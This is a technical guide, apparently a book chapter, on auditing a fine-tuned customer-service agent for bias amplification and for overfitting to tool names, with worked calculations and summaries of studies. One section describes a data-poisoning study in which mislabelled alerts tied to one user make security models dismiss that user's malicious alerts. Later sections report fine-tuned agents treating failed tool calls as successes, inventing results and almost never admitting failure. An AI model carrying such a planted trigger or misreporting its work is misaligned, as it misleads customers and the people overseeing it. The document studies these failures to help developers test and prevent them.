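The simplest cause of amplification arises after training, when the agent chooses an action. Suppose training went perfectly and the model gives escalation a probability of 60% for an ambiguous claim from group A and 40% for one from group B. What it then does depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice. If the model gives an action the probability $p$ and there is only one alternative, the agent takes that action at temperature $T$ with probability

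$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At temperature 1 this equals $p$. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, which squares the odds. Group A's odds of escalation rise from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises the probability from 60% to 69%. At temperature 0 the agent always takes the likelier action.

| | Group A escalated | Group B escalated | Gap (points) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60% | 40% | 20 | |
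| Agent, temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| Agent, temperature 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 38.5 | 18.5 |
| Agent, always the likelier action | 100% | 0% | 100 | 80 |

The three agents have the same weights and differ only in temperature. Developers have good reason to use a low temperature, since a randomly chosen tool call can break a task. Many would not think of temperature as a setting that affects fairness.

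The 100-point result depends on the two rates lying on either side of 50%. If staff had escalated 80% and 60%, an agent that always took the likelier action would escalate everyone, and the gap would disappear. Fraud reports are usually rare. If the rates were 8% and 4%, a temperature of 0.5 would lower them to 0.75% and 0.17%. The gap would shrink from 4 points to about 0.6, but group A customers would go from twice as likely to be escalated as group B customers to more than four times as likely. For rare actions, the shop should check the ratio as well as the difference.

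The calculation also simplifies how agents work. Real claims differ in their details, so the model's probabilities will vary and even a strict rule will rarely produce a gap of 100 points. An agent that writes out its reasoning before calling a tool makes many small choices, and temperature affects all of them.

Still, there is good evidence that the decision rule can matter this much. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the predictions of Zhao and colleagues' model and found that it labelled people as men 75.6% of the time, against a true rate of 71.2%. They adjusted the threshold until the totals matched, and amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' purpose-built correction had only reduced it to 0.021.

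### What training adds

The most direct test suggests that models often overshoot the rates in their training data, whereas the calculation assumes that they learn those rates exactly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They reworded each question 25 times and built training sets in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets and checked which group's answers the models gave.

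On the questions covered by the training data, the models' answers were more skewed than the data. The average amplification ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. An amplification of 12 points would turn a 70:30 split in the data into about 82:18 in the answers. A low temperature doesn't explain this, because the pattern remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers. Sampling at temperature 1 therefore doesn't necessarily prevent amplification.

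On questions the training data did not cover, the models mostly leaned less than the data did. If agents behave the same way, the shop's risk is greatest on the kinds of claims most common in its data.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers roughly matched the mixture in the data. This is encouraging for agents, many of which reason before they act. However, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that asking models to explain their hiring decisions may amplify bias. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Liu and colleagues trained their models on reasoning written to support each answer, while Tan and colleagues only changed the prompt. The shop should test its agent with the reasoning setting it plans to use.

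The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to predict. Suppose the shop rewards the agent for matching what staff decided. If the agent escalates ambiguous claims from group A with probability $e$, its average reward on them is $0.6e + 0.4(1-e)$, which is highest when $e = 1$. For group B, the best value is 0. In theory, this reward pushes the agent to a 100-point gap, even at temperature 1. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the two training sequences that ended in reinforcement learning amplified the least. They suggest that once most of the model's attempts at a question agree, the attempts receive similar rewards, so there is little to learn from. The average reward is still highest when the agent always escalates group A's ambiguous claims and never group B's, so it would be unwise to rely on training stalling before the agent reaches that point.

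### Filters, teachers and logs

Some amplification happens before training starts. The usual filter keeps only successful trajectories, so it can remove one group's conversations more often than another's. If a teacher model completes 80% of tasks for customers who write fluent English and 50% for those who don't, two groups of equal size will make up 62% and 38% of the training data. The agent then gets less practice with the customers the teacher already served worse.

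The filter can also widen the gap in decisions. Suppose the teacher escalates 60% of ambiguous claims from group A and 40% from group B, as the staff did, and the shop keeps only the trajectories in which the teacher's decision matches the staff's. If the teacher and staff decide independently within each group, they agree to escalate 36% of group A's claims and agree to clear 16%. Escalations then make up 69% of the remaining group A claims and 31% of the remaining group B claims. The filter squares the odds of escalation, as a temperature of 0.5 does, so the gap grows from 20 points to 38 before training begins.

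A teacher model can pass its preferences to a student model through training data that seems unrelated to them. Liu and colleagues gave teacher models opposite political, educational or religious leanings, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, including one on school arithmetic. Smaller models trained on these answers acquired their teacher's leanings in every combination tested, even when teacher and student came from different model families. A shop that balances the customers in its synthetic conversations could therefore still give its agent a bias from the model that wrote them.

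Retraining the agent on its own logs can widen the gap with each round. At temperature 0.5, the agent's first round of decisions has a gap of 38 points. If the shop trains the next version only on those decisions, the gap grows to 67 points in the second round and 92 in the third, because each round squares the odds again. If the original staff decisions make up half of every new training set, the gap grows more slowly and levels off at 80 points. At temperature 1, with perfect learning, the gap would stay at about 20 points.

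The logs can also make the bias look justified. Suppose 10% of the ambiguous claims in each group are fraudulent, and the investigator catches every fraud that the agent escalates. Out of 100 ambiguous claims from each group, the shop would confirm about seven frauds in group A and three in group B, only because it investigated more of group A. An agent trained on confirmed frauds would learn that group A is riskier.

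These loop figures are calculations, and no one seems to have published measurements of such a loop in a working customer service agent. The closest evidence here comes from preference training.

### Preference training

In preference training, a person or model picks the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. The comparison records which answer won but not why. Suppose the shop's supervisors compare pairs of conversations, and the employee who writes the clearest and kindest replies also escalates group A more often. The supervisors pick that employee's conversations for those replies, and the agent also learns to escalate group A more often.

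Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately created this situation, using mentions of AI as a harmless stand-in for a bias. They trained a model to give good answers that mentioned AI and bad answers that didn't, then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without the word 79% of the time. Human raters produced nearly the same imbalance. Training on these pairs raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

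A small share of biased pairs was enough to amplify the bias. The researchers mixed these pairs into ordinary preference data, trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) on the mixture, and used it to pick the best of several answers. When 5% of the pairs were biased, the picked answers showed about as much amplification as with the original biased set. At 3%, the effect had not yet appeared.

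In a separate experiment, they trained two clean models, which had no built-in link between quality and the word, against a reward model based on the full biased set. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The 5% figure applies to picking among finished answers, so the paper doesn't show that 5% is enough to bias a clean model through reinforcement learning.

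The amplification depended on the link between bias and quality. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, picking the best of several did not increase the bias. With even a slight difference in quality, the rate of biased answers rose from 11% to 33%. So before the shop uses preference data, it should check whether the conversations supervisors prefer also contain more escalations of one group.

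Hahm and colleagues also repeated the whole process, collecting new comparisons from the best model of each round. Both answers mentioned AI in 3% of the pairs in the first round and 65% by the fifth. Amplification then slowed, partly because few pairs still contrasted a biased winner with an unbiased loser, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist this kind of problem also limited how much the answers improved. They held the bias to between 59% and 67% of answers, but their answers beat the starting model's only 64% to 70% of the time. A third design let the bias reach 100%, and its answers beat the starting model's over 90% of the time.

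### A skew tied to one person

A bias can also apply to a single name. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small models, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, to classify computer security alerts as harmless or malicious. They used 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 of them harmless, then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all wrongly labelled harmless. Both fine-tuned models classified all of Alice's malicious test alerts as harmless.

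Their overall accuracy rose from about 18% before fine-tuning to 82.7%. That is still a poor result, because a program that dismissed every alert would have scored about 85% on the original data. The researchers point out that a security team could easily take it for a real improvement. They don't report how often the models missed malicious alerts from other users, so part of the 100% may be a general tendency to dismiss alerts.

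When trained without the mislabelled alerts, the 8-billion-parameter model still dismissed 20% of Alice's malicious alerts, and the smaller model dismissed 71%. Adding the mislabelled alerts clearly made the larger model worse, but the smaller one was already failing at most of these alerts, probably because 85% of the alerts in the data set were harmless. Developers should worry about this imbalance at least as much as about the planted skew, because it can occur without an attack.

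The researchers planted this skew, which makes it data poisoning. A model would learn an accidental skew in the same way, because the loss depends on the labels, regardless of how they got there. Suppose an employee's job is to test the company's defences, and analysts routinely close the alerts this employee triggers as false alarms. A model trained on the analysts' decisions may learn to ignore the employee's account, even when someone has stolen the password.

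### Hiring and tool choice

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a tool-calling agent on trajectories with a known gap between groups and then measured the gap in its actions. Even indirect evidence is scarce for agents that lend money or recommend products. The closest measurements are of hiring decisions and choices between equivalent tools.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten base models with versions their developers had trained further to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to invite to an interview, while the researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile. The further-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the base models to invite older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. For the Olmo models, whose developer publishes the intermediate versions, the researchers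 traced the shift to supervised fine-tuning.

The same stage produced the largest improvement in choosing applicants by skills, job history and degree. A developer who measured only how well the model matched people to jobs would have seen only that improvement. However, the study doesn't show amplification in the strict sense, because nobody measured the age gap in the training data. Some of the models may have learned a bias that was already just as strong in the data.

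The models' decisions also became more alike. After further training, the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. One shop can't see this in its own audit, because the effect arises when many companies fine-tune similar models on similar data, so that when one company's agent treats a customer as suspicious, the others do too.

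A developer can't assume which group a model will favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models with matched résumés and found that older models reproduced a preference for white applicants, while models from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured applicants with names typical of Black Americans, by up to 3 points. A developer who replaces the base model should therefore repeat the audit and look for gaps in both directions.

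Tool choice raises a different kind of fairness problem, between businesses. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models sets of five tools that could all do the same job, such as reporting the weather. They measured how far each model's choices were from an even split, using

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

where $P_i$ is the share of requests that went to tool $i$. If one tool gets 60% of the requests and the others 10% each, $\delta$ is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the choices would have to change to make the split even. They calculated this once for the tools and once for positions in the list, since models tend to favour tools listed early, and averaged the two. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.38.

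The researchers also trained one model further on 3.5 million tokens of text about a single provider's tool, and the model's preference for that provider grew. This is the study's closest result to fine-tuning, though the text was tool descriptions rather than trajectories. Raising the temperature reduced the bias only modestly. This bias matters for the shop once its agent can choose between several couriers or payment services. If 90% of the recorded conversations use the same courier because it was once the cheapest, the agent may keep choosing it after the prices change.

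### Running the audit

The first step is to count how often each group received each outcome in the training data. For the shop, the outcomes are a refund, an escalation, a request for more proof and a refusal. It should calculate the rates within each group before and after filtering, because the filter may have changed them. It should also break the counts down by source, because a gap that comes from two employees needs a different response from one that appears throughout the data. Counting the teacher's conversations separately shows what the teacher contributed.

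Raw gaps can mislead if the groups' claims differ, so the reviewers in the shop's example judged the claims without seeing the addresses. The shop also needs to know who belongs to which group, and many companies avoid collecting this information. Wang and Russakovsky argue that a system should rarely predict sensitive attributes, but that labels people supply themselves are very useful for measuring bias.

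The second step is a paired test. The shop copies an ambiguous claim, changes only the customer's district, and runs the agent on both versions, resetting the simulated shop in between. Any consistent difference must then come from the district. The shop should compare the agent's tool calls and their arguments as well as its written replies, since the agent can reply politely while filing an unjustified fraud report.

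One run per case isn't enough when the agent's choices are partly random. Bone and colleagues ran every version of a case 20 times and swapped the order of the applicants halfway through, because models often favour the first option. The shop should test at the temperature it plans to deploy, since a test at temperature 1 could miss nearly half of the gap that appears at 0.5. It should also vary the wording. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* that questions about social groups produced 5% to 26% more biased answers when reworded without changing their meaning.

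Changing only the name may miss a bias triggered by other details. Tan and colleagues made 4,000 variants of 100 résumés without names, varying details such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and the details together led them to favour applicants who seemed to be Chinese or white men. A delivery address, a foreign phone number or imperfect English could have the same effect, so the shop should run separate pairs for each.

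*PopResume* (2026) points out that paired tests can reveal a disparity without showing how it arises, and that inserting an attribute by hand breaks its natural links with other attributes. If customers in district A tend to order at night and report losses late, a copy that changes only the district may describe a kind of customer who is rare in practice. The shop should therefore also compare the agent's decisions on real held-out claims that the reviewers judged equally suspicious.

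The third step is to compare the gaps in the data, the base model and the fine-tuned agent. The figures below, in percentage points, are invented to show how to read the comparison.

| Data | Base model | Fine-tuned agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | The agent reproduces the bias in the data |
| 20 | 0 | 38 | Training or the temperature amplifies it |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | The agent inherits the base model's bias |
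| 0 | 0 | 15 | The count missed something, such as a related attribute or a teacher's preference |

A gap of zero in the base model is informative only if the model can do the task. Before fine-tuning, Karlsen and Eilertsen's models missed none of Alice's malicious alerts, but their 18% accuracy on mostly harmless alerts suggests that they labeled nearly every alert malicious.

A single training run is also weak evidence. Wang and Russakovsky found that models trained with different random seeds had almost the same accuracy but often differed considerably in fairness. The shop should train several versions if it can, and test them on enough cases to tell a real gap from noise. It should not replace its own test with a standard bias benchmark. When Liu and colleagues ran three such benchmarks on their models, the scores did not consistently match the leanings that training had created.

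### What reduces the gap

Removing names and addresses from the training data is worth doing where the agent doesn't need them, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest that it won't be enough to remedy bias.

Evidence that cleaning the text reduces bias is mixed. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) removed stereotypes from a large set of texts and added copies of sentences with the genders swapped. They fine-tuned three models on the result, and several bias scores improved compared with the original models. But when they fine-tuned the same models on the uncleaned text, many of the scores improved by as much or more, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have caused much of the improvement. The shop therefore needs to compare its agent with one trained on the uncorrected data, as well as with the base model.

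Swapping the groups correctly was also hard. A person checked 100 results for each attribute and found that simple word replacement was right for 40% of the sentences about gender, 23% of those about age and 6% of those about religion. A more careful method raised these figures to 77%, 78% and 46%, but changed very few of the sentences about age and religion. The district should be easier to swap in the shop's conversations, because it appears in a few known fields.

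Salimian and colleagues had better results when they fine-tuned models on loaded questions about social groups, reworded and group-swapped versions of those questions, and ordinary questions. The share of safe answers rose from 54.7% to over 88.9%. The test used the same six kinds of rewording as the training, which probably inflated the result. Answers that declined to choose between the groups could also count as safe, but an agent handling a claim has to make a decision.

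The most plausible reason these two studies' results differ is how closely the training matched the test. Salimian and colleagues trained the models on the kind of answer they wanted, whereas Görge and colleagues changed background text and hoped that the models' answers would follow. Liu and colleagues' finding that leanings were strongest on questions covered by training fits this explanation.

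The shop could address this directly by writing matched pairs of trajectories for ambiguous claims. In each pair, the same claim comes once from group A and once from group B, and the agent follows the written policy and takes the same action both times. Nobody seems to have tested this on a tool-calling agent. Where the original decisions conflict with the policy, the shop should correct or remove them, because adding other data may not help. When Liu and colleagues mixed general task data into their unbalanced sets, the amplification persisted.

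If the agent already has a bias, the training method affects whether further training can remove it. Liu and colleagues started from eleven versions of a model with different political leanings. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought all eleven close to neutral. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, left them near where they had started unless most of the new examples favoured the opposite side. Some of the sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture of examples. The shop should therefore try supervised fine-tuning on balanced data first. It should then repeat the paired test, because supervised fine-tuning also produced some of the strongest amplification when the data was skewed.

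The last option is to change how the system decides. Raising the temperature would reduce amplification, but it would add randomness to every other tool call, including refunds. For tool choice, Blankenstein and colleagues had a model filter out the irrelevant tools and then picked at random among the rest. This greatly reduced the bias, and the system could still handle most requests.

The shop could adapt this to fraud reports by having the agent sort claims into clear, suspicious and ambiguous, and having an ordinary program send a random half of the ambiguous ones to the investigator. The gap between the groups would then be zero on average for those claims, whatever the model had learned from the staff. Bias could still enter if the agent labeled more of group A's claims suspicious, so the paired test would have to cover the sorting too.

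## Testing whether the agent learned the task or only its interface

Once the shop has screened and audited its data, it can start training. The next risk is that the agent overfits to the 4,000 conversations. The standard check for overfitting misses a form of it that matters a great deal for agents.

### Training loss and validation loss

The standard check is to keep some of the data out of training. The shop could train on 3,600 conversations and hold back 400. It would track the training loss, which is the average loss on the 3,600, and the validation loss, which is the average on the 400. Both fall at first, because the model is learning things that hold in most conversations, such as looking up an order before refunding it. If training continues long enough, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off and then rises. By then the model is memorising details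 of individual conversations, such as one customer's order number, which don't help with other customers. Developers often keep the version with the lowest validation loss.

When the shop divides its data into training and validation sets, keeping all runs of a task in the same set prevents a model from getting a low validation loss by memorising the training tasks. Boisvert and colleagues' τ-bench conversations, for example, included up to ten runs of the same task, so a random split would put most tasks in both sets.

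Even then, all 4,000 conversations use the same tool names. Suppose one model chooses the refund tool by reading its description, while another has only learned that `issue_refund` tends to follow a complaint about a lost parcel. Both give the recorded call a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If the shop renames the tool `create_refund`, the first model might still give the right call a probability of 0.9, while the second gives it 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. The shop couldn't detect this difference during validation, because no validation conversation contains the new name.

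*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) points out that rewards have the same weakness. Both models make the same calls on the training interface and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the one that reads descriptions. The other model may even do well on unfamiliar tasks as long as the tools look the same, because it has overfitted to the interface rather than to individual examples.

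Validation loss can also be a poor predictor of whether an agent completes its tasks. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four kinds of model that learned to control a robot arm by copying demonstrations. Validation loss ranked them in the wrong order and did not predict which random seed would do better. Errors on held-out demonstrations were still useful for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken runs. Controlling a robot arm is very different from customer service, but supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to copy recorded actions, so the shop should use the loss only for those two purposes and judge everything else by testing the agent on real tasks.

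### The renamed-tool test

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, measured how much agents depend on familiar names. Their test works as follows:

1. Take an existing benchmark and leave its tasks, scoring and tool behaviour alone.
2. Put a small program between the agent and the benchmark that replaces the tool names in everything the agent reads. In one simulated web shop, `search` became `find` and `click` became `press`. The agent still gets a description of what each tool does.
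3. When the agent uses a new name, translate the call back so that the benchmark runs it as usual. When it uses an old name, return an error.
4. Repeat the test with meaningless symbols (`z1`, `z2` and so on) instead of synonyms.
5. Compare the agent's scores under all three sets of names.

Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the meaning of the original and made the task neither easier nor harder. The performance gap is

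$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

where $s_0$ is the score with the original names, $s_1$ with synonyms and $s_2$ with symbols. A negative gap means that renaming cost the agent points. (One passage of the paper subtracts the other way round, but its results use this version.)

The most dramatic result came from WebShop, a simulated online shop with only two tools. AgentLM-14B, an open model fine-tuned on agent trajectories, scored 61.2 with the tools' original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols, an average drop of 57.4 points.

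A drop like this is evidence of overfitting only if renaming doesn't make the task harder for every model. In general it doesn't seem to, as long as the agent can read descriptions of the tools. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) replaced the tool names of a software-repair agent with generic labels, and the agent's success rate fell only from 74.0% to 73.5%. Masking keywords in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4%.

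### Results across 16 environments

Gu and colleagues ran the test in 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from another, AgentGym. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned four open models and tested them before and after. Across the ten environments, renaming lowered the models' scores by an average of 1.9 points before training and 8.1 points after.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between environments. The table below shows four of them for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores described in text, in SciWorld it carries out simulated science experiments, and in Maze it finds its way through a maze from written descriptions.

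| Environment | Tasks | Version | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 200 | Untrained | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| | | Trained | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 200 | Untrained | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| | | Trained | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | 200 | Untrained | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | | Trained | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Maze | 25 | Untrained | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| | | Trained | 16 | 28 | 24 |

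On ALFWorld, training raised the model's score on the ordinary test from 46 to 51. With renamed tools, the trained model scored about 37, while the untrained one scored 47 and 52, so training made the model worse at the same chores when the tools had unfamiliar names. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would miss this and conclude that training had helped a little. With 200 tasks, the 5-point gain could easily be chance, but a loss of more than 10 points is harder to explain that way.

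The other rows show more transfer. On SciWorld, training added 26 points with the original names and about 10 with the new ones, so roughly two fifths of the gain carried over. On WebShop, about nine tenths did. Gu and colleagues conclude that training on trajectories teaches some real skill along with the shortcut, and that seems right for most of these environments.

The Maze result shows a different problem. Training cut the ordinary score from 80 to 16, or from 20 mazes out of 25 to 4, even though the training data included 215 maze trajectories. Renaming then didn't lower the score further, and the gap is positive, at +10. A developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that the Maze agent was robust, when it had lost most of its ability. The same model fell from 88 to 20 on Wordle, a word-guessing game. This may be because training replaced the long reasoning that such puzzles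 need with the shorter style of the recordings, but the experiment can't confirm this. Over all ten environments, the model's average score with the original names fell slightly, from 57.6 to 54.3. The big gains on WebShop, BabyAI (a game of following instructions) and SciWorld did not make up for the losses elsewhere, although the worst losses came from environments with only 20 or 25 tasks.

### Complications

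Some models that had no training on these trajectories also did badly with new names. GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 on AgentBench's version of WebShop with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.3 with symbols. So part of AgentLM's drop with symbols may come from the test itself. The synonym result is better evidence, because all three commercial models tested kept most or all of their scores with synonyms, while AgentLM-14B's fell to 4.4. Gu and colleagues didn't test the Llama 2 models AgentLM was made from, so there is no direct comparison on AgentBench before and after training.

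The symbols also removed more information than intended. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the program replaced ordinary words in the instructions as well as action names, so the agent read that it could "z1 an object" from "the z2". In a few environments, the renaming barely involved tools. AgentBench's ALFWorld test, for example, changed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that the agent had to write before each step, so it measured the agent's reliance on a format.

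Tajdini and colleagues repeated the WebShop test on the 7-billion-parameter AgentLM. Synonyms cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5, which confirms the main finding. But it scored 75.7 with neutral names such as `function_01`, whereas in Gu and colleagues' test symbols had cut the same model's score from 55.2 to 2.4. The two teams' set-ups differed in several ways, and it isn't clear which of these matters.

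One explanation for the rerun's result is that synonyms, unlike unrelated labels, remind the agent of the old words. Some of Gu and colleagues' AgentGym data fits this. On WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4B called tools by their old names 4.0 times per task and scored 50.6 when the new names were synonyms, compared with 0.09 times and 75.0 when they were symbols. On SciWorld, though, symbols gave slightly worse results, so a developer should test both.

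Gu and colleagues suggest that agents rely less on the interface when they have few tools to learn and plenty of examples. Trained models lost between 21 and 31 points on SciWorld, which has 26 actions and 2,120 trajectories, but almost nothing on SQLGym, which has one action and 3,000 trajectories. The WebShop results also fit this explanation. AgentLM, trained on 351 WebShop trajectories, collapsed, while the AgentGym models, trained on 3,930, mostly held up, though they were also newer. Weather is an exception, since Qwen3-8B showed no loss despite 19 tools and only 311 trajectories, but this may be chance because there were only 20 Weather tasks.

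If the pattern is right, the shop is in a fairly good position, with three tools and 4,000 conversations. It should worry most about the fraud escalation tool, because few conversations use it.

A larger model isn't necessarily less sensitive to changed names. On AgentBench's database tasks, AgentLM-14B scored about 38 with the original names, synonyms or symbols, while the 70B version fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and 13.3 with symbols. Newer models do seem less sensitive, at least before further training. In a test by Tajdini and colleagues, the user asked for a cheap or fast option, but the slower or more expensive tool had a familiar name and the better tool had a new one. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 24.2%, while the newer Qwen3.5-4B's fell only from 84.2% to 83.1%.

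Commercial developers also take this dependence into account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) says the company trained the model on specific tools, including the file editor `apply_patch`, and reports 35% fewer failed edits when developers used the new built-in version. That version changed the format of the call as well as the name, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of naming. For a later coding model, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends the exact version of the tool used in training and warns that other custom tools need "more tuning and experimentation".

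### Measuring reliance directly

In the renamed-tool test the agent has to use the new names. Gu and colleagues also measured what it does when it has a choice. They listed every tool under both its original name and a synonym, explained that the two did the same thing, and counted how often the agent used each. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

$$IR = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}\right)^{1/K}$$

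where $K$ is the number of tasks, $a_k$ is the number of calls to the original names in task $k$, and $b_k$ is the number of calls to the synonyms. The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference, and a value of 3 means that the agent used the original names about three times as often. The researchers ran each test twice, with the order of the names swapped, and combined the results.

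This average, a geometric mean, stops a few long tasks from dominating the result. Suppose an agent calls a synonym once in one task and an original name 20 times in another. The two ratios are 1/2 and 21/1. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which would suggest an overwhelming preference for the original names, while their geometric mean is only 3.2.

Before training, most models either scored close to 1 on ALFWorld and SciWorld or preferred the synonyms. Training raised Gemma3-4B's score from 0.99 to 4.37 on ALFWorld and from 0.88 to 7.69 on SciWorld. The medium-sized AgentLM reached 15.5 on AgentBench's ALFWorld.

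But a value near 1 is weak evidence that an agent is safe. On AgentBench's WebShop, the medium-sized AgentLM had a value of 1.00 and the largest 0.93, even though both models' task scores had collapsed after renaming. Qwen3-8B had a value of only 1.42 on AgentGym's ALFWorld, where renaming lowered its task score by 14 points. The formula may be part of the reason, since an agent that makes no countable calls also gets exactly 1. More importantly, an agent that uses both names when both are available may still fail when the familiar one is removed. If the shop has time for only one of the two tests, it should run the one that removes the familiar names.

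### How reliance changes during training

Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of trajectories and tested it after each pass. On database tasks, the early passes raised the ordinary score but lowered the scores with renamed tools, and Interface Reliance rose. In later passes, the scores with renamed tools recovered, narrowing their gap with the ordinary score. The recovery was weaker on Linux command-line tasks, and in a separate run on SciWorld the gap lasted through all eight passes.

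*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a harsher test. The researchers kept a tool's familiar name but rewrote its description to forbid its use. Accuracy was lower than on the ordinary test by 30 points for the untrained model, 68 points after 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 50 points after 800 steps.

A developer who stops training at the best ordinary score could therefore pick the most brittle version. More training only sometimes helps, so the shop should run the renamed-tool test on several saved versions. Overfitting to an interface doesn't take many passes over the training data. Gu and colleagues' standard fine-tuning recipe used only one.

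### What it looks like in deployment

The clearest sign that an agent has overfitted to its interface is that it calls tools by names that no longer exist. When SciWorld's tool names were replaced with synonyms, the trained Gemma3-4B made 13.2 such calls per task, compared with 0.15 before training. Untrained models rarely made them except in SQLGym, where the original "name" is a standard label for database code that they probably already knew.

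Often the agent doesn't recover even when the error message contains the correct command. In one WebShop run, the agent tried to click on an option and received an error with the instruction to use `press` instead. It then tried to click on something else. If the shop renamed its refund tool, the agent might likewise keep calling the old name until it reached its step limit.

The failure is worse when the agent behaves as if the call had worked. Lv and colleagues had a tool reply that it was obsolete and name its replacement. Compared with the ordinary test, accuracy fell by 8.5 points for the model without fine-tuning and by 45 to 48 points for the fine-tuned model, depending on the length of training. The fine-tuned model often treated the reply as a success and invented a result. The shop's agent might likewise tell a customer that a refund was on its way when no refund existed.

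Some software updates change what a tool call does without producing an error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) examined GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. If an agent creates a code repository and gives only its name, version 1.3 of the server makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent fine-tuned on recordings from version 1.4 could learn to omit the privacy setting. If the company then went back to version 1.3, the same call would publish the code. In other cases the behaviour changed but the tool's description did not, so even an agent that read every description would have had no warning.

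### A test plan to fix before training

The shop should choose its tests, and the results it will accept, before training starts. Otherwise it may favour tests that the agent happens to pass. It should also run every test on the base model, because a low score alone could mean either that the test is hard or that the agent is bad. A sensible minimum is for the trained agent to beat the base model with both the original and the new tool names. By that standard, Qwen3-8B would pass on SciWorld and WebShop but fail on ALFWorld and Maze.

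The plan starts with held-out tasks, which use the same three tools but involve customers and problems that don't appear in any training conversation. More tasks give a more precise score. At a success rate of around 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 tasks and about 20 with 25.

The next test uses held-out tools, which *Toolcompass* (2026) defines as tools that never appear in training and whose specifications the agent first sees at deployment. They may still do similar jobs to familiar tools. The shop could add a store-credit tool to its simulated environment, along with tasks that need it. If the agent keeps issuing refunds instead, it probably hasn't learned to choose tools by their descriptions.

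The shop can rename the tools as Gu and colleagues did, using both synonyms and symbols and rejecting the old names. It should first read the rewritten instructions to check that they still make sense. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite data, has a milder version that is easy to automate. It changes only the first word of each name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. If the shop uses one set of new names to choose between saved versions of the agent, it needs a second set for the final test, because the chosen version's score on the first set will be too high.

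Lv and colleagues also changed the format of tool calls and results, which their agents mostly handled. The agents had more trouble when a tool's behaviour changed. In one test, a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 was changed to multiply it by 0.1. Its description gave the new number, but the fine-tuned model still tended to use the old one. The shop could test for this by making the refund tool take amounts in cents instead of euros. An agent that still assumed euros would enter 40 for a €40 order and refund only 40 cents.

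The shop should also include some tasks that the agent can't complete, for instance because the refund tool is down and there is no alternative. The agent should then tell the customer that it can't complete the task. When Lv and colleagues created such failures, the model admitted them 12.2% of the time before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned versions did so at most 0.3% of the time. Every recording in the training data ended in success, so none showed an agent giving up.

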